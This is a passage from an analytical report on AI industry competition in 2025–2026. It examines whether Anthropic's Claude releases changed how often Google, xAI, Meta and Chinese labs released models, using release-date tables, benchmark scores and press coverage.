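Chips probably explain some of Google's release pace. Google trains Gemini on its own processors, called TPUs. It trained Gemini 2.0 on its Trillium chips, which it made generally available to cloud customers on 11 December 2024, the same day it released 2.0 Flash. The next chip, Ironwood, became generally available around the time of Gemini 3. The timing is weak evidence, because Google can use a chip long before renting it out. Pichai's explanation for the wait in 2026 is more useful. He said the next generation needed a much larger base model, which is the model that pretraining produces. Google can give a pretraining run more chips, and Pichai said frontier work had priority for them.

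Pichai has nevertheless presented Google as moving fast. In Alphabet (2025), the transcript of a July earnings call, he pointed to I/O as evidence that Google was "shipping at an incredible pace". At the next I/O, he described the year since the last one as a period of incessant launches (Pichai, 2026, *I/O 2026*). He made both remarks during a long wait for a flagship model. They are accurate if one counts products, as Google tends to do. In the race between models, however, Google "almost looked quiet" next to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026).

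The third prediction, that Google's launches should come soon after Anthropic's, has little support here. Leaving out Carbon, the five flagships since Gemini 1.5 Pro came, on average, 49% of the way from one main Anthropic release to the next. Unrelated schedules would give 50%, and OpenAI's average was 30%. Gemini 3 Pro came out before Opus 4.5, so Google can't have been responding to that model. Carbon followed Fable 5.2 by at least a day, and if it falls near the start of its interval, the average will drop to about 41%. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol among the models launched in the days before Argon's announcement. Launches were so frequent by then that almost any date would have been close to another company's release.

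### What Google did about coding

Google began working on coding agents before Claude Code existed, and its early announcements didn't present them as a response to anyone.

| Date | Step | Rival named as the reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | Limited test of Jules, a coding agent | None |
| 6 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro update, with better coding | None |
| 25 June 2025 | Gemini CLI, a coding agent for the command line | None |
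| July 2025 | $2.4 billion deal for Windsurf's technology and some of its staff | None |
| 18 November 2025 | Antigravity, a programming app built around agents | None |
| April 2026 | "Strike team" to improve coding models | Anthropic, by unnamed sources |

Some of these steps still look like attempts to catch up. Gemini CLI does much the same job as Claude Code and came out four months after it, though OpenAI had released a command-line agent in between. Google's most immediate rival in the Windsurf deal was OpenAI, whose attempt to buy the company had just collapsed. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers, and released Antigravity four months later.

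In April 2026, The Information reported that Google DeepMind had formed a team of researchers and engineers to build better coding models, led by Sebastian Borgeaud, who previously ran pretraining for Gemini. heise online's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* attributes the move to a growing belief inside DeepMind that Anthropic's coding tools were better than Gemini, and Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models* attributes it to pressure from Anthropic's recent releases. These accounts all rest on the same report, so they count as one piece of evidence, although Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026) mentions three sources for the plans and quotes a leaked memo in which Brin told staff to "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution".

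*Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), a separate Reuters investigation carried by The Business Times, reports that Brin urged DeepMind to move faster at a meeting of hundreds of employees in April, as Anthropic was previewing Claude Mythos. In August, Google replaced Hassabis as head of DeepMind with his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, and began moving some teams from the lab into the main company. Reuters connects the reorganization to Google's effort to regain the lead in models, but doesn't attribute it to Anthropic alone.

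*Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (Dina, 2026) reports that Google was also in talks that month to buy Mechanize, a startup of about 35 people that trains AI agents to write software, for more than $1.5 billion. That is over $40 million per employee.

The fourth prediction therefore holds only in part. Google's executives haven't publicly named Anthropic as the reason for any of the events in this record. Pichai came closest in July, when he said coding and agentic coding were areas where Google needed to improve. According to The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*, he was answering analysts who wanted to know whether Google had ceded the frontier to OpenAI and Anthropic. Rivalry with Anthropic also isn't the only reported motive. Brin sees coding as a step towards AI that can improve itself, which would be a reason to invest in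 it even if Claude were not a strong competitor.

Much of this effort wouldn't appear in a list of releases. The strike team is also working on models for Google's own engineers. These are trained on Google's private code, and Google reportedly can't release them publicly. Google also made training in AI coding tools mandatory and began tracking which employees used them. In February, AI wrote about half of Google's code, while the head of Claude Code said it wrote nearly all of Anthropic's. Closing that gap might help Google build models faster, but the benefit would come late and be hard to trace to Anthropic.

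### The flagship that never came out

Google seems to have delayed a flagship model in 2026 because it trailed rivals in coding. Pichai said in May that the next major model would arrive in June. By August, Google had delayed it by two months because internal tests showed that it still lagged behind rivals in areas such as coding, according to Reuters. The model, widely expected to be Gemini 3.5 Pro, never came out. Mills adds that poor morale at DeepMind contributed to the delay.

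Google's competitors had apparently raised the standard for a new flagship, and Google held back a model that fell short. If Google had kept to its June date, the wait after Gemini 3.1 Pro would have been about four months instead of more than seven. Claude's lead may therefore have lengthened the wait, whereas critics would expect it to shorten it, though OpenAI's models were also part of the comparison.

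Gemini 4 looks more like a hurried release. Google said in late July that it had started its most ambitious pretraining run yet for the model, and outside testers had Argon about ten weeks later. 9to5Google had expected it in November or December. Bloomberg reported that some employees found Argon's performance lacking, which Google called inaccurate. Carbon followed within six weeks, and from 15 December Google will redirect all of Argon's developer traffic to it. However, Google tested Argon with a restricted group for two weeks before opening it to the public, a precaution it could have skipped to release the model sooner.

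Google then released Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon within nine days in November, advertising all three for coding. They are different sizes of the same generation, so only Carbon counts as a new flagship.

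## xAI and Meta

xAI and Meta took much longer than OpenAI and Google to answer Claude Code. OpenAI and Google both had command-line coding agents out within about four months of it, while xAI took almost 15 months and Meta more than 17. In the meantime, xAI kept releasing general models, and Meta went a whole year without a new flagship. Then, in the second week of July 2026, both companies began releasing a new model every four to six weeks.

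### xAI's releases

Elon Musk launched xAI in March 2023. It is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX, and is called SpaceXAI. The table's dates up to April 2026 come from Epoch AI, except the one for Grok 4.1. According to LexisNexis' *Elon Musk's X rolls out Grok 4.1 model, end-to-end encrypted Chat*, xAI introduced that model quietly between 1 and 14 November 2025, so the table uses 1 November.

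| Model | Date | Days since previous | ECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 2 | 13 August 2024 | – | 130.8 (December version) |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 188 | 139.1 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 142 | 147.1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1 November 2025 | 115 | – |
| Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 | 108 | 154.3 |
| Grok 4.3 (beta) | 17 April 2026 | 59 | 148.9 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 82 | – |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 35 | – |
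| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | 40 | – |

The gaps between xAI's releases shrink from 188 days to 40, but xAI numbers everything after Grok 4 as a minor version. Between whole-number versions, the gap shortened only once, from 188 days to 142. When Grok 4.7 came out, 439 days after Grok 4, there was still no Grok 5. *What to Expect from Grok in 2026* (2025) had expected Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026. By August, according to CometAPI, which resells access to AI models, the target was the end of the year.

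Some minor versions were large changes, though, so setting them all aside goes too far. Grok 4.7 has a new, larger base model than Grok 4.6, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026). BestHub's *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5‑T V9‑Medium Model* reports that the base model behind Grok 4.20 had 0.5 trillion parameters and its successor had three times as many. The successor is probably Grok 4.5, since xAI trained both with data or help from the same coding company. Grok 4 reportedly had 3 trillion parameters, so Grok 4.20 must have had a new base model too.

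Counting only releases with a new whole version number or a new base model leaves Grok 2, 3, 4, 4.20, 4.5 and 4.7, with gaps of 188, 142, 223, 141 and 75 days. By this count, xAI slowed down after Grok 4 and returned to its earlier pace in July 2026. It has had only one clearly short gap since, which is weak evidence of a lasting change.

The full list isn't much stronger evidence of a faster pace. xAI released three models in the 468 days between Grok 2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and five in the following year. A constant rate would produce at least five in the second period about 24% of the time. Splitting the record at Fable 5 instead gives about the same figure.

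xAI's launches don't follow Anthropic's either. On average, they came 54% of the way from one main Anthropic release to the next, about what chance would give. Three were very close to a Claude launch, but two of those came first: Grok 3 a week before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Grok 4.7 a day before Opus 5.5. Only Grok 4.3 came just after one, the day after Opus 4.7.

Release dates don't always show how hard a company is racing. At xAI, Musk wanted to release models faster than the company could. In the second week of December 2025, he promised Grok 4.20 "in 3 or 4 weeks", according to Gizbot's *After Murmurs Around ChatGPT 5.2, Elon Musk Confirms Grok 4.20's Launch Timeline*, but it took nine or ten. In August 2026 he gave the same estimate for Grok 4.7, which took between five and six weeks.

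### Grok Code Fast 1

xAI released its first coding-focused model, Grok Code Fast 1, on 28 August 2025, 50 days after Grok 4. It was a small, cheap model for routine programming. Notebookcheck reports that xAI pitched it as a "speedy daily driver" for developers who found stronger models too slow, and put its speed at 160 tokens (word fragments) per second, against 92 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

According to Verdict, xAI built it from scratch, with a new architecture and a training set rich in programming material, so it was not a variant of Grok 4. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI releases agentic coding model aimed at high speed* (2025) describes how the company also adjusted the model's behaviour with the makers of the coding tools that would offer it. So xAI must have begun work on it well before August, and possibly before Claude Code became popular.

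The model cost $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. But at launch, programmers could use it for free in seven coding tools, including GitHub Copilot and Cursor, according to gihyo.jp (2025). Heavy use while it was free wouldn't show that programmers preferred it to Claude. Futurism later wrote that users found it had sacrificed deep reasoning for speed and was well behind Claude.

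xAI didn't follow it up for a long time. The next Grok model that xAI presented mainly as a coding model was Grok 4.5, 314 days later. In between came three general releases, including Grok 4.1, which xAI advertised for creative and emotional conversation. If fear of losing programmers to Claude had been driving xAI's schedule, one would expect the opposite in those months, when Claude's lead in coding was at its firmest.

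### Musk on falling behind

xAI's problem was specific to coding. Grok 4 tied with OpenAI's o3 for the highest ECI score when it came out, and Grok 4.20 was within two points of the leader. But in March 2026, a few weeks after Grok 4.20, Musk admitted at a conference that Grok was behind Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in coding. The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"* reports that the company aimed to close the gap by the middle of the year.

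Musk was already rebuilding xAI. Ten of its twelve co-founders had left, six of them since January, and The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again* reports that the company was also cutting staff. To improve its coding models, xAI hired two senior executives, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, from Cursor, a startup that makes a popular AI code editor.

In April, SpaceX announced a $60 billion deal for Cursor. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reports that some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok for technical work because rival tools were better, and that some xAI employees were writing code with Claude. The deal gave xAI training data as well as engineers. According to BestHub, xAI used a large amount of Cursor's data in the later training of its next base model, and Musk had complained about the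 quality and coverage of Grok 4.20's training data.

xAI began testing its own coding agent, Grok Build, with paying subscribers in May, which Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026) describes as an attempt to catch up with Claude. Grok 4.5 followed in July. Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, calls it the first model xAI trained with Cursor. Musk described it as "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That roughly met his mid-year target, although Anthropic had by then released Fable 5, a tier above Opus.

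Of the rivals covered so far, xAI comes closest to the sequence that Anthropic's critics describe. Musk, its chief executive, named Anthropic among the companies ahead of it in coding. xAI spent heavily to catch up, and then its releases came faster and were all aimed at coding. But Musk also named Google and OpenAI, so xAI would still have been behind if Claude had been weaker. SpaceX had also just gone public when Grok 4.5 came out, which gave xAI investors to impress.

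xAI made a large gain between two closely spaced releases, whereas OpenAI in the previous winter had simply divided its progress into smaller steps. By SpaceXAI's figures, Grok 4.7 scored 38.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long command-line tasks, where Grok 4.6 had scored 20.3% only 40 days earlier. Grok 4.7 still trailed Fable 5.1, which scored 57.9% on that test and led by 51.8% to 46.3% on Cursor's own benchmark. The two models were about level on DeepSWE, another software engineering test. Grok 4.7's main advantage was its price of $2 per million input tokens, compared with $10 for Fable 5.1.

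### Meta's missing year

The table shows Meta's flagships from Llama 3 onwards. It leaves out Llama 3.2 and 3.3, which scored lower than Llama 3.1.

| Model | Date | Days since previous | ECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | – | 122.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | 96 | 129.0 |
| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | 256 | 133.0 |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 368 | 154.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | 92 | – |
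| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | 27 | – |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September 2026 | 28 | – |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | 40 | – |

Llama 4 was a failure. Its best released version scored slightly lower than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet update from the previous October, and about 12 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was then the leader. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, overhauled the company's AI work after the disappointing launch. According to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026), Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the effort. The new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, dropped the Llama name. (Two of the published counts of AI releases missed Muse Spark, probably for that reason.)

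Axios attributes the overhaul to Llama 4's reception and to the general lead of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Meta says its aim is "personal superintelligence", so coding doesn't seem to have been the reason. Meta's interest in programmers became visible only afterwards. *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, published by Meta, lists coding among several major gains. In August, Meta launched a coding agent, Muse Code, along with Muse Spark 1.2, the model that powers it (Campbell, 2026, *Meta introduces Muse Code, its take on a coding agent*). The press saw the launch as a challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI.

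A month later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) announced further gains in coding and credited "months of broad adoption" of Muse Code and the company's API, although Muse Code was only four weeks old. In October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) described the new flagship as a model for personal and professional agents, so coding was not the model's main purpose.

### Meta as a comparison case

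Meta's gap between flagship models grew from 256 days before Llama 4 to 368 days between Llama 4 and Muse Spark. During the longer gap, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI released 16 main models. Opus 4.5 came out 135 days before Muse Spark. If competition shortened every company's release intervals, Meta should have released models faster in 2025 than in 2024, since it had the money and faced the same rivals as the other companies.

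This is enough to reject the claim that competition speeds up every company, but it is only weak evidence against the narrower claim that competition speeds up companies that already have something good to release. After Llama 4, Meta apparently had no such model close to ready. It needed new leaders, a new team and a new model family, which would have taken many months regardless of competition.

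Competition may even have made the wait longer. Meta trailed the leader by 11.9 ECI points when it released Llama 4 and by 3.3 when it released Muse Spark, so it closed 8.5 points of the gap. Its own score rose 21.5 points over the 368 days, but the leader's rose 13.0. The time needed to catch up that far is

time = points to close / (own rate − leader's rate)

which, at 21.4 and 12.9 points a year, comes to about one year. If the leaders had stood still, Meta would have closed the same 8.5 points in about 146 days. The calculation assumes steady progress, and it ignores the help that Meta got from methods its rivals had already made public or shown to work. But it illustrates why a company that refuses to launch far behind the frontier has to wait longer when the frontier moves faster. Google's decision not to release Gemini 3.5 Pro looks like a milder case of the same thing.

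Meta was also less exposed to competition from Claude than OpenAI was. It gave Llama's weights away and earned its money from advertising, so it had few paying programmers to lose. A good comparison case would be a company that released no faster than before even though it sold coding tools, had a competitive model and kept its organization intact. Meta lacked all three of those features in 2025.

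The result also depends heavily on the date of measurement. In June 2026, Meta was a fair example of a company that had not sped up under competition. By mid-October it had released four models in 95 days. If Meta's flagships had come at a constant rate since Llama 3, the chance of at least four between Fable 5 and early December would be about 3%, or 7% with Llama 3.2 and 3.3 included. This is stronger evidence of a change than any other company's flagship record provides so far. However, the earlier rate looks unusually slow because it includes the long rebuilding year, and three of the four releases were updates to Muse Spark.

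Several companies reached a turning point in July 2026. xAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came out one day apart, a month after Fable 5, and two weeks later Google began releasing Flash models faster. Fable 5 may have influenced the launch dates, but xAI had already bought its way into coding in April, and Meta had been rebuilding since the spring or summer of 2025.

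## Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai

Chinese developers compared their models with Claude more openly than the American companies did, and several marketed those models as cheap replacements for it. Their release dates are much weaker evidence that Claude led them to release models faster. Alibaba and Moonshot sped up for part of 2026, Z.ai kept roughly the same pace, and DeepSeek slowed down.

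### The release record

Most of the dates below come from Epoch AI. The DeepSeek dates come from the company's developer documentation (DeepSeek, 2025). The table leaves out small models and minor updates.

| Company | Model | Date | Days since previous | ECI | Coding-focused? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 26 December 2024 | – | – | No |
| | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 25 | – | No |
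| | R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 128 | – | No |
| | V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 85 | – | No |
| | V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 102 | 146.6 | No |
| | V4 (preview) | 24 April 2026 | 144 | 149.7 | No |
| | V4.1-Flash | 10 September 2026 | 139 | – | No |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | 29 April 2025 | – | – | No |
| | Qwen3, July update | 25 July 2025 | 87 | 145.0 | No |
| | Qwen3-Max | 24 September 2025 | 61 | 144.2 | No |
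| | Qwen3.5 Plus | 16 February 2026 | 145 | 147.0 | No |
| | Qwen3.6 Plus | 31 March 2026 | 43 | 149.4 | No |
| | Qwen3.6 Max (preview) | 20 April 2026 | 20 | 149.8 | No |
| | Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 29 | 153.2 | No |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | 11 July 2025 | – | – | Yes |
| | Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 118 | 146.1 | No |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 82 | 148.4 | No |
| | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 83 | 151.4 | Yes |
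| | Kimi K2.7 Code | 12 June 2026 | 53 | 150.1 | Yes |
| | Kimi K3 | 17 July 2026 | 35 | – | Partly |
| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 98 | – | Partly |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 | 28 July 2025 | – | – | Yes |
| | GLM-4.6 | 30 September 2025 | 64 | 141.0 | Yes |
| | GLM-4.7 | 22 December 2025 | 83 | 143.8 | Yes |
| | GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | 51 | 146.5 | Yes |
| | GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 55 | 150.7 | Yes |
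| | GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 70 | 152.7 | Yes |
| | GLM-5.3 | by 21 August 2026 | at most 66 | – | Yes |
| | GLM-5.4 | 23 November 2026 | at least 94 | – | Yes |

Z.ai, which is called Zhipu in China, has no separate line of coding models. It sells its GLM models largely through the Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers, so the table counts the whole series as coding-focused. The latest possible release date for GLM-5.3 is 21 August, when *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) discussed the model.

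DeepSeek's list has seven model releases in 2025, including minor updates, and only five in 2026. The 144-day count before V4 understates the wait, because outsiders could use an experimental version of V3.2 from 29 September 2025, 207 days before V4. V4.1-Flash also may not count as a flagship, since China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) describes it as a small model that DeepSeek says can beat some flagships.

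DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on 17 June 2024, three days before Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That September, before Claude Code existed, it ended its separate coding line by merging Coder-V2 into its general model, V2.5.

Alibaba kept a line of coding models but rarely added to it. The largest Qwen2.5-Coder came out on 12 November 2024 and Qwen3-Coder on 22 July 2025, 252 days later. Alibaba released no general models for 84 days after Opus 4.5, then released four in 92 days. The table slightly exaggerates this pace because it mixes Alibaba's Plus and Max tiers. It also ends in May 2026, so it can't show how Alibaba's pace changed after Fable 5.

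The gaps between Moonshot's releases fell from 118 days to 35, then rose to 98 before K3.1 Pro. K2.7 Code, the release most clearly aimed at programmers, scored slightly lower on the ECI than K2.6, so it adds a short gap without an advance in general ability.

Z.ai was the steadiest of the four. Each release from GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.2 added between two and four points on the ECI, so unlike OpenAI, Z.ai was not splitting its progress into smaller and smaller releases. The two releases after GLM-5.2 took an average of 80 days each, up from 65 before. Any pressure from Fable 5 in June 2026 did not shorten the gaps between Z.ai's releases.

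### Claude becomes the model to match

The models that Chinese companies chose for comparison did change. The table gives the main ones they named at launch.

| Model | Date | Main models named for comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | June 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, largest version | November 2024 | GPT-4o |
| Qwen3-Coder | July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
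| GLM-4.6 | September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2-Exp |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra |

In November 2024, Alibaba claimed that its best coding model matched GPT-4o, although programmers already thought highly of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Eight months later, it compared Qwen3-Coder with Claude Sonnet 4. But DeepSeek presented V3.2 mainly as a reasoning model and named only OpenAI and Google in its comparison.

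In its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI acknowledges that K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but says it did much better than Opus 4.8 at speeding up code for graphics chips. Three months later, Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that K3.1 Pro cost half as much as Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

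### Models for use inside Claude Code

Chinese companies also made their models work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Claude Code runs on the programmer's computer and sends requests to a server, normally Anthropic's, but the programmer can change the server's address in the settings. If another company's server accepts requests in Anthropic's format, Claude Code works as before, with a different model writing the code.

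Moonshot accepted Anthropic's request format when it launched Kimi K2. Alibaba launched Qwen3-Coder with instructions for using it in Claude Code, Z.ai tested GLM-4.5 inside Claude Code and sold it for use there, and DeepSeek added the format with V3.1 in August 2025. This is solid evidence that the companies wanted Claude's customers, but it is little evidence of when they would otherwise have released a model, because supporting a second request format takes far less work than training a model. The companies also used other tools that programmers already had. All four accept requests in OpenAI's format, and Alibaba built its own coding agent, Qwen Code, from Google's Gemini CLI.

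The timing of the first models fits a reaction to Claude better than anything else in the Chinese record. Kimi K2, Qwen3-Coder and GLM-4.5 came out within 17 days of each other in July 2025, about five months after Claude Code. That is long enough to retrain an existing model for long programming tasks, though probably not to build one from scratch. But the three launches also came six months after R1, when DeepSeek's Chinese rivals were trying to win back attention, and Z.ai launched GLM-4.5 on the last day of Shanghai's annual World AI Conference.

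### Restrictions and accusations

In early September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by firms based in China or other countries where it doesn't sell Claude, wherever those companies operate. It cited national security and said such firms could use Claude to build competing models.

Z.ai responded almost at once by offering Claude users help with switching, free use of GLM and a coding subscription at a fraction of Claude's price. However, GLM-4.5 had been on sale for more than five weeks, so Z.ai was advertising an existing model. On 5 September, the day the news spread, Moonshot released an update to Kimi K2 with better coding, and Alibaba released a preview of Qwen3-Max. The dates alone could make both releases look like replies, but neither company could have prepared a model in a day.

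On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said they did this for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It did not name Alibaba or Z.ai. The three accused companies did not immediately answer reporters' requests for comment.

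Outsiders can't check the figures because Anthropic holds the account records, and Anthropic used the same announcement to argue for export controls on chips. If the figures are right, DeepSeek's share is under 1% of the total, so V4 is unlikely to have depended on it, but Moonshot's share is large enough to have helped with coding and tool use.

Anthropic said that when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Claude's releases may therefore have sped up a rival by giving it better training material. This differs from the pressure that Anthropic's critics usually describe, because it would speed up even a company that did not fear losing customers. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, so a company without access to Claude would have had another source of training material.

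### Competition within China

R1 had an immediate effect on DeepSeek's neighbours. Moonshot launched its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day and got far less notice for it. Nine days later, on the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday, Alibaba launched Qwen2.5-Max and said it beat DeepSeek-V3. Companies don't usually launch products on that day, and the comparison makes the reason fairly clear. Neither event had anything to do with Claude. (R1 also made OpenAI promise earlier releases.)

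By 2026, many more companies were competing. An article in 新智元 counts at least 28 flagship releases by ten Chinese companies between 1 January and 22 September, or one every nine and a half days. Most of that pace comes from the number of companies. The average company on the list released a flagship about every 95 days, while Anthropic, by the same article's count, released one every 33 days.

Chinese companies also learn from each other unusually quickly, because most of them publish their models' weights and describe their methods. DeepSeek introduced a way of handling long inputs with less computation in the experimental V3.2 in September 2025. Z.ai used it in GLM-5, which came out less than five months later. An American company would have had to work out a domestic rival's method for itself or hire somebody who knew it. Published weights also let any cloud company sell the same model,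 so its maker can't rely on keeping customers once a better open model appears.

Open-weight models can also have two release dates, because the weights may come out after the company starts offering the model. Moonshot offered K3 through its own services on 17 July and promised the weights by 27 July. It offered K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were out. Using the weight release dates would put each launch up to two weeks later but would hardly change the gap between them.

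#### The stock market

Z.ai and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in the second week of January 2026. Z.ai had released GLM-4.7 seventeen days before its shares began trading. The company had an obvious reason to show investors a new model, though nothing proves that it timed the release to the listing.

Because Z.ai and MiniMax are publicly listed, investors can sell their shares when they fall behind. When Moonshot launched K3 on 17 July, Z.ai's shares fell 28.5% and MiniMax's fell 15.6%, according to *Kimi K3发布后，最慌的不是英伟达*, an article on the Chinese business site 钛媒体. Z.ai's shares fell another 19.6% on the next trading day, for a two-day loss of about 42%. The article attributes the falls to investors seeing how briefly a model company's lead might last. No Anthropic release is known to have caused a comparable drop in Z.ai's shares, and after such a loss Z.ai will watch Moonshot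 at least as closely as it watches Claude.

Moonshot has reasons to impress investors. China Daily cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion and planned to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027. The report appeared in the same month as K3.1 Pro.

### Holidays and clusters

Z.ai released GLM-4.6 one day after Claude Sonnet 4.5. It acknowledged in its announcement that the model still trailed Sonnet 4.5 at coding, so it had edited the text after Sonnet 4.5 launched. The timing of the release may have had more to do with China's October holiday, when much of the country stops work for a week, because GLM-4.6 came out the day before it began. DeepSeek released the experimental V3.2 on the same date as Sonnet 4.5, and almost certainly earlier, because Beijing is 15 hours ahead of California at that time of year.

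Two larger clusters of releases raise the same problem. According to 新智元, four Chinese companies released flagships in the week before the Lunar New Year, which fell on 17 February 2026, and four did so between 20 and 24 April. The first cluster includes GLM-5 and Qwen3.5 Plus, which came out 6 and 11 days after Opus 4.6. The second includes Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4, which came out 4 to 8 days after Opus 4.7.

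Both clusters could be read as replies to Claude, which would support the charge, but other releases, actual or expected, could also explain their timing. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day as Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 in the middle of the April cluster. The press had also reported in January that DeepSeek would launch V4 around the New Year, though it did not do so until April. DeepSeek's Chinese rivals had good reason to release their models first, given how R1 had affected them a year earlier.

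Two rough tests help to compare the explanations. For Claude, the first table has 27 releases that can be placed between one main Anthropic release and the next. On average, they came 48% of the way through the interval, which is about what chance would give. But ten came in the first fifth, where chance would put about five. Ten or more would land there by chance only about 3% of the time. The two clusters account for five of the ten, and if each cluster counts as a single event, that probability rises to 19%.

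Six of the 29 releases came in the seven days before the Lunar New Year, the May holiday or the October holiday. Those weeks make up only 6% of the period covered. If release dates were random, that many would fall in those weeks less than 1% of the time, or about 8% of the time if each holiday is counted only once.

The holiday calendar therefore matches the release dates somewhat better than Claude's releases do, but the difference is too fragile to be strong evidence. Two of the six releases came exactly seven days before a holiday, so a slightly narrower window would exclude them. Four releases (GLM-4.6, GLM-5, Qwen3.5 Plus and DeepSeek V4) fit both explanations.

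### Matching Claude and hurrying because of it

Competition from Claude can push a company to release a model earlier than planned, but using Claude as the standard for that model's quality can work against an early release, as it did with Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro. Z.ai's ECI score rose about 16.6 points a year from GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.2. At that rate, requiring its next model to score three points higher before launch would delay the release by about 66 days.

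In October 2026, 快科技's *国产最大最强大模型GLM-5.5有望月底发布* (2026) relayed unconfirmed meeting notes that put the launch of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 at the end of that month or early in November. The notes described a model of 2.5 to 3.5 trillion parameters that would reach the level of Claude Fable. Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder, had already said that a Chinese model would reach that level in 2026, after Musk predicted it would take until 2027.

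The launch then slipped. *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (吕, 2026) reports that by 23 November, Z.ai's management expected to release GLM-5.5 in December. The new model is about four times the size of the one it replaces, and *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (快科技, 2026) reports that Chinese developers were short of funding and computing power. Trying to compete with Fable probably made the wait longer.

Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a smaller model, because its large one was late, and gave it to Coding Plan subscribers before any formal announcement. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reports that it added the ability to understand images and improved coding. The release looks like a response to competition, and some of the pressure came from other Chinese companies, since Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash could already handle images and GLM-5.3 could not.

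Fable 5 went off the market on 12 June 2026, the day Moonshot released K2.7 Code, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days later. Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*, reports that GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) discusses K3's launch in the context of the withdrawal. Moonshot can't have planned K2.7 Code around the withdrawal. Z.ai might have brought GLM-5.2 forward by a few days, but if so, the reason was Fable 5's absence.

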